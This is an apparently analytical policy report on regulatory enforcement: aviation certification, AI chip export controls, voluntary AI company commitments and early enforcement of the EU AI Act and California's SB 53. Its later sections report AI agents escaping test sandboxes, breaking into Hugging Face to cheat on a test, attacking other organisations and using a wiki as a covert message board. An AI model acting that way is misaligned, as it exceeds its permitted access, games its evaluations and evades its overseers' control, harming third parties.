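FAA head Stephen Dickson told Congress that the certification system was not broken, though it could improve, and aviation's long record supports this. In 2024 Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight was one in 13.7 million boardings between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes. The risk was about one in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977. From 2009 until January 2025, no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than a few people.

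Flying became safer partly because engines and navigation improved, and because airlines have their own reasons to avoid crashes, as chemical companies did to avoid explosions. Regulators also did a good deal to spread the lessons of accidents. Independent investigators publish the causes, and the FAA can make every operator of an aircraft model fix the same fault. Since 1976 pilots have also been able to report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, the space agency, and the FAA usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. This arrangement resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. At the top is the power to ground a fleet, which cost Boeing about $20 billion when regulators used it on the MAX.

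So the MAX is better evidence of how an effective system can decay than of a system that never worked. The FAA had ample legal power before the first crash, but it didn't know enough about MCAS to see a reason to use it.

### Chip exports: a small agency and a large market

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China, mainly to slow Chinese military development. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, issues the licences and investigates violations.

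The bureau's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, while its funded positions rose from 403 to 585, according to the congressional auditor GAO. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July 2026 that the enforcement unit had 299 positions and $122 million, and that its resources were "spread too thin". *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026) asks for 669 positions and $301 million, and for 65 enforcement officials overseas instead of 25.

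Nobody knows how many chips have reached China illegally. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers the period up to the end of 2025 and measures chips by their computing power, so a newer chip counts as several of Nvidia's H100s. Its median estimate is equivalent to 660,000 H100s, about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

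Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. Its researchers added up the cases in indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100s, then adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases. They also estimated the size of the illegal market from reports about sellers in China. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, though both methods rely partly on the same journalism. The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling is detected. The researchers' central guess is 25 per cent, but they consider anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible.

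Prosecutors have brought some large cases. They charged three people over an alleged scheme to divert Supermicro servers, which Epoch AI values at $2.5 billion. A plea deal in another case, against the company Hao Global, involved 1,776 H100s, about 0.3 per cent of the median estimate.

The bureau's total fines also rose, from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Kessler offers this as evidence that companies no longer treat penalties as a cost of doing business. But the three settlements Kessler names, with Applied Materials, Cadence and Bosch, concerned manufacturing equipment, design software and other electronics, so they provide little evidence of whether the bureau can stop AI chip smuggling.

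Becker's formula shows how hard that is. The maximum civil penalty for a large shipment is twice its value. Suppose a smuggler buys chips for $100 million and resells them for $175 million, a markup within the range Epoch AI reports. With a 25 per cent chance of paying the maximum $200 million, the expected fine is $50 million, less than the $75 million gain. The chance would have to exceed 37.5 per cent to deter the smuggler. The real chance is probably well below 25 per cent, because investigators may learn of a shipment but be unable to punish anyone for it. Prison sentences of up to 20 years add to the deterrent, but only for people American police can arrest.

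### When superiors do not want a case

Some of the bureau's investigators blame their superiors as well as their workload. Dozens of investigations into suspected shipments of Nvidia chips to China almost stopped in 2025, according to CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026). Investigators grew so frustrated with interference from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others that they began passing cases to the FBI. "Cases died inside Commerce," said a former official quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026).

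The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that investigators suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel told the investigators by email that Kessler, their superior, had allowed Nvidia to contact them about the case. Some officials feared that this had tainted the investigation, and it moved to the Justice Department, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026).

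The account rests mostly on unnamed officials. No charges are public, and the Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, reports that Kessler told the investigators to go by the book too. The transfer may even have protected the case. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that smuggling does happen (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*), but in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) he says he does not believe Megaspeed was involved. Lutnick is due to testify on 17 December.

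The bureau's trade blacklist, the Entity List, provides evidence that does not depend on anonymous sources. American companies need a licence to sell controlled goods to anyone on it. The bureau made 465 additions in 2023 but none between 9 October 2025 and late July 2026, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic critic of the administration, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). In November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China, the government also suspended for a year a rule that extended the blacklist to companies majority-owned by those on it. The bureau blacklisted Megaspeed in November 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*), about two years after the investigation began and two weeks after it became a public scandal.

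A government may have good reasons to relax the controls. Nvidia and some officials argue that it is better for the world to depend on American chips than on Chinese ones. But a government that thinks a rule is too strict can change it openly, so that everyone knows what the law requires. If it keeps the rule but fails to pursue violations, honest exporters lose sales to those who cheat.

### The policy at the end of 2026

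The US government now lets Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China, including the H200, under licence. Records released by a House committee show that the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, although it was not clear how many had arrived (Inquisitr, 2026, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*). Kessler had told Congress in July that very few H200s had shipped (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Legal sales on the scale approved could reduce smuggling without any improvement in enforcement, because companies that can buy the chips legally don't need to smuggle them.

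On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules for data centres abroad. It now requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, and makes sellers check who ultimately owns their customers (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Days later the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said no further restrictions were needed (Associated Press, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports*).

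Many in Congress disagree, and its leaders plan to attach three export bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. These chips are a generation ahead of the H200. The bills had not become law by 4 December, when Faisal (2026) described the plan in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Another bill before Congress would require companies to track their advanced chips, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

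### What money can and cannot fix

The three regulators had different combinations of problems, and a larger budget would help with some much more than others.

| Problem | Data protection | Boeing 737 MAX | Chip exports | Can money fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few staff | About 200 people for most of the largest companies' cases | About 45 FAA staff overseeing 1,500 at Boeing | 299 enforcement positions | Mostly |
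| Dependence on the company for expertise | Some | Severe | Some | Partly |
| Political reluctance | Suspected | Managers overruled specialists | Alleged by investigators | No |
| Limited jurisdiction | Other countries' authorities must wait for Ireland | Minor | Severe | Very little |

Staff shortages are the easiest problem to fix, and more staff might pay for themselves. Mollenkamp reports in *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* that Lutnick made this argument for the export bureau. The proposed increase of $179 million would fund 370 more positions at about $480,000 each. In 2025 the bureau imposed fines of about $1.1 million per enforcement position. But that figure depended on a few very large settlements, and there may not be many more to find. An agency that has to justify its budget with fines may also prefer to pursue rich American companies rather than smugglers who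 are harder to catch and may be unable to pay.

New posts also help only if people fill them and stay. Nearly 20 per cent of the bureau's staff had left, according to a Bloomberg report that Transport Topics republished as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

Expertise is harder to buy. In 2019 the FAA's acting head estimated that the agency would need 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself. The United States could afford that, but the best engineers can often earn more at the companies they would oversee. The EU's AI Office has the same problem. Even an excellent FAA engineer could not have known about a simulator session that Boeing kept secret, so funding has to come with a duty for companies to disclose such results and protection for employees who report them. Nvidia similarly knows far more than the export bureau about who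 buys its chips, and has developed software to help detect smuggling.

More money does not overcome political reluctance, since a minister who can stop current investigations can probably also stop the extra ones it would fund. A second authority with its own powers seems to help more. The European board raised Ireland's fines, foreign regulators grounded the MAX before the FAA did, and the export bureau's investigators could turn to the FBI. However, overlapping authorities duplicate work and can slow each other down, as happened with the GDPR's consultations. They are also less useful when both answer to the same political leader, as the Commerce and Justice departments do.

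Regulators who lack jurisdiction mainly need new laws or agreements. Forty more American officials overseas could visit more data centres, but only where the host government lets them in. American inspectors have no power to look for chips inside China, where, according to Epoch AI, it is not illegal to sell chips that the United States has restricted. The American government has most control before a chip leaves the manufacturer, when it can refuse a licence until the seller shows who the customer is.

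## Do AI companies keep voluntary commitments?

The American controls on AI chips are binding law, but most rules for the companies that train AI on those chips began as promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to President Joe Biden's White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The commitments carried no penalties, and nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept them.

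### Scoring sixteen companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined what all 16 companies had disclosed about keeping these commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. Two of them separately scored every company on every indicator, using only material the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

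The average score was just over half. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73, while Apple came last with 13. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 per cent, and the next eight about 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments better matched what the first group was already doing, in which case the companies with the best scores may have had the least to change.

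Companies did best where a promise cost little or helped them to sell their products.

| What the company had to show | Companies that showed it (of 16) |
|---|---|
| It reports what its models can do | 16 |
| It belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| It reports which uses of its models are inappropriate | 15 |
| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| It tests for all the risks named in the commitments | 2 |
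| It empowers its trust and safety teams | 2 |
| It has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| It helps citizens to understand the technology | 0 |

Some of these numbers are out of date. At the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let a government institute test their models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

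The average score for protecting model weights was 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero, though some of them mostly don't develop their own models and so had few weights to protect. The highest average, 92 per cent, was for marking AI-generated images and sound, but half of the companies made no models of that kind and got their points by default. Without those points, the overall average would be nearly seven percentage points lower.

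### Disclosure and conduct

The study measures what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that protects its model weights well still scores zero on that commitment if it publishes nothing about its security, and it may have good reason to withhold details that could help a thief. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company can also earn a point while acting against the purpose of the promise. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its messaging services prevents the detection of child abuse.

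There is less evidence about conduct, and it is less systematic. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher quoted in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, judged after the first year that most companies were technically keeping most commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report flaws but excluded ways of getting round a model's safeguards, which the vague wording of the commitment allowed. OpenAI's scheme excluded all problems with its models. Yet a few months later, OpenAI received both available points for rewarding outside reports in the study by Wang and colleagues. OpenAI may have widened the scheme since then, or the scorers may have been more generous.

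OpenAI rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week, according to a Washington Post report that Transformer cites. An insider said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI had promised to test its models but had not said for how long, so it is hard to call this a breach.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a later New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI had the highest score of the sixteen companies. One of the five points it missed was for empowering its trust and safety teams, but fourteen companies missed that point, so it gave little warning about OpenAI in particular.

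The scores also have no baseline, so a company that would have tested its models anyway gets the same credit as one that started testing because it had promised to. The study therefore provides some evidence about compliance but almost none about effectiveness. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they changed as a result of a commitment.

### The Seoul frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a more definite promise. They included the leading American developers, Mistral AI of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu AI of China. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would explain how the company assessed severe risks, what level of risk it considered intolerable, and what it would do if a model approached that level. Each company also promised not to develop or release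 a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

Ten of the sixteen companies that originally signed the Seoul summit commitments had published a safety framework by about the time of the Paris summit: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. xAI had only a draft, which it promised to finish within three months and finished in six. At the end of 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with frameworks: the same ten plus Magic and Nvidia, which had joined the commitments after the Seoul summit. The six original signatories missing from that count faced no penalty.

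Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a framework by a given date, but not whether the company follows it, which is much harder. Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them, and it had described the first version as experimental. The dispute was partly about what counts as releasing a model, and nobody had the authority to decide that.

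The Seoul commitments let companies revise their frameworks, so a company can also keep a promise by changing what the promise requires. In April 2025 OpenAI added to its framework that it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with one to publish regular risk reports, arguing that a pause by one company would achieve little if its competitors continued.

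Both changes resemble the behaviour of the developer that would test its system only if it expected its rival to. They may be sincere, and even sensible for each company alone, but they make a framework least reliable when competition is strongest. California has since passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

### The White House accord of 2026

The Trump administration obtained new promises from AI companies after several incidents in which AI models got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. On 29 September 2026, the president and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

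*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight that each company agreed to set up. In the first, the company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) in training and in use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats. It also has to stop its models from hacking into systems. In the second, an internal team checks that these controls work, and in the third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them. In the fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

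The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The signed text states that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). It mentions no penalty for a company that breaks the agreement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

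The original accord had no dates, but the White House announced some on 3 December, after the companies met with its AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up the internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire the outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
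| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the board committee meet and review compliance |

The dates make the accord much easier to check. On 1 January, a journalist can ask each company for the name of its auditor. But the accord sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, and its last commitment is only to "aim" for a meeting, in the words of the White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post).

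The administration has hinted at consequences without naming any. In October its task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force first acted after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Such warnings may work for a while, as they did for the British water inspectors who bluffed about prosecution, but companies will learn a lot from how the task force treats the first company to miss a deadline.

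### A start or a substitute for law?

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, criticizes the accord in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026). He objects that AI companies remain free to decide what their own oversight covers and how extensive it is.

The accord's text supports this criticism. An outside auditor must assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a developer plans to search its records for signs of hacking once a month, and does so, an auditor can truthfully report that the control works, even if a model could do serious damage in a day. The auditor's report then goes to the company's board, and none of the accord's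 four layers includes publishing it. The accord provides for detection, but it leaves enforcement decisions to the company and has no sanction.

Secrecy is a wider problem with the administration's voluntary approach. A separate framework lets the government review the most advanced models before release, but a coalition of advocates complained in September that the framework was confidential (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). If outsiders cannot read the framework, they cannot check whether companies are keeping their commitments under it.

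Defenders answer that voluntary commitments are quicker to agree and easier to change than laws, and that they let policymakers test ideas before making them compulsory. Speed matters because an AI model can be obsolete within a year. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the accord as "a start" that the whole industry could accept, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants the industry to slow down, also called it a start. Voluntary commitments can also be durable. Nobody cancelled the promises of 2023, whereas Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, which had imposed some binding duties.

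The argument about trying out ideas is probably the best of these, but it depends on somebody recording the results. Eighteen months after the first companies signed in 2023, researchers who searched hundreds of documents could not tell what many of the companies had done. Lawmakers could learn from the accord that the promises were too vague, but not which safety measures worked or what they cost. They could learn more if the companies published their auditors' findings, with sensitive security details removed.

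Critics also worry that a voluntary accord will take the place of a law. Basu recounts that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the signing as proof that the companies were already "accepting responsibility". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Stating that preference may weaken the companies' promises by making regulation less of a threat. The American programmes on toxic chemicals and metal finishing suggest that companies cut pollution partly because they feared regulation.

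### Who could make a broken promise costly?

Customers such as banks and government departments can make an AI developer's voluntary commitment legally binding by writing an audit requirement into the contract. But buyers mainly care about their own risks, and a model may break into a computer system whose owner never bought anything from the developer. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme failed on pollution for a similar reason.

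Investors have a lot of money at stake. In a leaked prospectus for a public share sale, Anthropic set out a path to a value above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", while OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company would delay its own share sale until it could make "confident safety decisions", according to Basu. A company worth $2 trillion could pay for most accidents, so if courts will hold it liable, its shareholders have reason to want it to be careful. They have much less reason to worry about a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth, and they share in the profits if it wins the race. American securities law punishes false statements to investors, so public companies have a reason to be accurate about safety, but a company that has warned of a danger is harder to sue for hiding it.

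Insurers can penalize a developer for breaking a commitment by charging it more. Suppose cover costs a developer $50 million a year if it passes an outside audit and $80 million if it does not. Refusing the audit then costs it an extra $30 million a year, even without a regulator. That would not deter the developer in the earlier example, which saved $200 million by skipping a test. The accord also does not require companies to buy insurance, and the largest can afford to go without. Insurers need a record of past losses to set a sensible price, and they lack one for the most serious risks from AI. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies.

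Auditors can only make a promise more credible if they are willing to fail the company that hired them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution for the state regulator. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 on an experiment with several hundred factories. For a randomly chosen group, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that was breaking the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The signatories of the accord will hire their own auditors, as the Gujarat factories did. A central fund and random assignment would be easy to copy, but the Gujarat auditors reported to a regulator that could punish factories, while the accord's auditors will report to a board.

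Consumer-protection law may be the quickest way to attach a legal penalty to a voluntary promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. In 2011, it accused Facebook of breaking several. Facebook paid no fine at first but accepted an order governing its conduct, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so a penalty may take years.

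Enforcement would also depend on whether the commission wanted to bring a case. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the commission's chairman helps lead the task force that agreed the accord's deadlines with the companies. He therefore knows what they promised, but might be reluctant to show that the administration's own accord had failed. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under state law.

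Deception law gives companies an unintended reason to be vague. A developer that promises to test every model for thirty days has made a false statement if it stops after seven, but a promise of "robust" controls is very hard to prove false. Companies that fear such cases will be tempted to promise less, or to promise it less clearly. The commitment to hire an auditor by 31 December is specific enough to be proved false, but the White House published it, and a prosecutor would probably want to find the same claim in the company's own words.

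## Have binding AI laws been enforced, and have they kept up?

A company cannot keep a law vague, as it can its own promises, because it does not choose the wording. By the summer of 2026, both the European Union and California had binding rules for the most advanced AI models, and an accident that July was the first large test of those rules.

OpenAI was testing experimental models as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, in an environment that should have kept them off the open internet. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the models got out through an unknown flaw in another company's software. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the test they were taking. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney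 General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI maintains that it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

More cases soon came out. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had attacked three outside organisations during tests. In September, researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public store of software components, in May (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A victim, a developer and a group of researchers brought these incidents to light, rather than regulators.

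### What the EU can do to a developer

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, those that can do many kinds of task, to document their models, follow copyright rules and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. But the European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act through its AI Office, could not punish violations until 2 August 2026.

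For a year, the rules were binding but not enforced. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that many developers published only a cursory summary of their training data or none at all. Some of the gaps were lawful, because models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Still, a summary takes little work to write, and companies had known for years that the requirement was coming.

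Cornelißen sets out the powers that the Commission now has.

| Power | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| Information | Demand documents and answers |
| Evaluation | Test a model, or have others test it, and demand access to it |
| Orders | Make a developer comply or reduce a risk; restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU |
| Fines | Charge up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

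The Commission can also fine a company for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers, or for refusing access to a model. Those fines matter because regulators depend on developers for most of what they know. Before issuing an order, the Commission usually holds talks with the company, which can offer its own remedies, and the Commission can then make them binding. The sequence resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, with a recall at the top.

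These penalties are large enough to influence a big developer. Suppose a company has an annual turnover of $30 billion and can save $200 million by skipping a safety test. The maximum fine is $900 million, so skipping the test loses money on average if the chance of that fine exceeds about 22 per cent. An order to leave the market could cost more. If a fifth of the company's sales come from the EU, a three-month absence would cost it $1.5 billion in revenue.

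Whether the chance of a fine is near 22 per cent depends on the people enforcing the law. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, fewer than the 45 or so FAA employees who oversaw Boeing's in-house inspectors. It gets some help from the EU's cybersecurity agency, which has been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and from a channel the AI Office has opened for whistleblowers. But the European Commission's *Call for participants* asks experts for advice on how to evaluate the riskiest models, so the AI Office is still working out some of its methods.

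Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which a group of think tanks, researchers and members of the European Parliament argue that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for example on how much computing power a company has used. Inspectors in Iraq had the same problem in the 1980s, when they could check only what the government had declared.

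### Four months of questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September, but Euractiv had already reported the requests on 26 August. The AI Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright. It asked a smaller group, which the Commission did not name, about safety. The safety questions covered how the companies guard their models against theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor what customers do with a model after release.

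Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said some developers got no request because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have been in that group at first. Both voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and made formal demands in October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

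Uuk reports that in November the Commission followed up by asking the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In early December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January, but the Commission said that it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So four months after it gained its powers, the Commission had not fined either company or formally opened a case against one.

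This is not slow by the Commission's standards. It opened its first formal case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against X in December 2023 and imposed a fine two years later. It has good reason to prepare carefully, since companies can challenge its decisions in court. But a developer may release several generations of models in two years, and by then an order about the model that escaped could be of little use.

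In September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, tried to make the threat credible in the meantime. Cornelißen quotes him as saying that the Act is "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and reports his reminder that the Commission can recall models. Regnier would not say when OpenAI had reported another incident, in which its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The date matters because the Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew of this one weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. If OpenAI reported it late, the Commission could prove that violation much more easily than it could prove that OpenAI managed its risks badly.

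### A test that went wrong

The Act may not cover the break-ins, because it exempts research, testing and development of a model before the developer puts it on the market, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Constantin reports that lawyers have argued that this exemption applies to the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which revealed the investigation, raised the same doubt.

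Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans think the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A developer that sells powerful models in Europe has to know what those models might do, and a test that endangers other companies suggests that it does not. This argument is plausible, but to accept it, a court would have to find a duty within an activity that the Act mostly does not regulate.

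Two details might weaken the exemption. First, it covers only models that have not reached the market, and according to Stan, one of the OpenAI models was the company's flagship. The exemption would be harder to claim if OpenAI was already selling that model in the EU, though the California complaint describes the versions involved as experimental. Second, the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". Agents loose on the internet were acting in the real world, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data, which hardly describes an escape.

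The drafters sensibly included the exemption to let laboratories experiment without paperwork. At the time, an unreleased model could do little outside the laboratory, but that was no longer true within two years of the Act becoming law in 2024.

The Act's duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets credit, have not taken effect. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment moved most of them to December 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products such as machinery to August 2028. People judged using these systems therefore have to wait at least sixteen months longer for protection. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready, and in November 2026 the Commission was still collecting comments on a template for one of the required assessments.

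### California's reporting threshold

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, publish a report with each new model above the threshold, and send California summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

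Unlike the EU's law, SB 53 plainly reaches the development of a model as well as its sale. Yet the state said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The statute's definitions explain how a serious incident can fall short:

| Critical safety incident | What else the law requires |
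|---|---|
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| Theft of, or unauthorised access to, model weights | Death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | A risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls | Materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour |

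Nobody appears to have been hurt at Hugging Face, and there is no sign that the damage came near $1 billion. It is less clear whether the last category applies. The agents got around their developer's controls when they left a test environment and went unnoticed for days, but a prosecutor would also have to prove deception and a real increase in the risk of catastrophe.

Under SB 53, regulators therefore receive few reports of near misses, which they could learn from before anyone dies. NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots, by contrast, collects mistakes that hurt no one. OpenAI has told the California Attorney General that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If none of those cases injured anyone, SB 53 may not have required the company to report any of them.

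Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says settling for that narrower law was a mistake. His earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to report within 72 hours any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including one in which a model acted on its own in ways no user had asked for. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Its wording might well have covered the Hugging Face incident, though lawyers could have argued about what "demonstrably" requires.

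In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53's requirement to follow its published framework when it released a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high risk for cyberattacks. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards in case the model acted against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous. Because companies write the frameworks they must follow, they benefit from any ambiguity in them.

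OpenAI itself has asked for a stronger law, which would also bind its rivals.

### The lawsuit rests on much older laws

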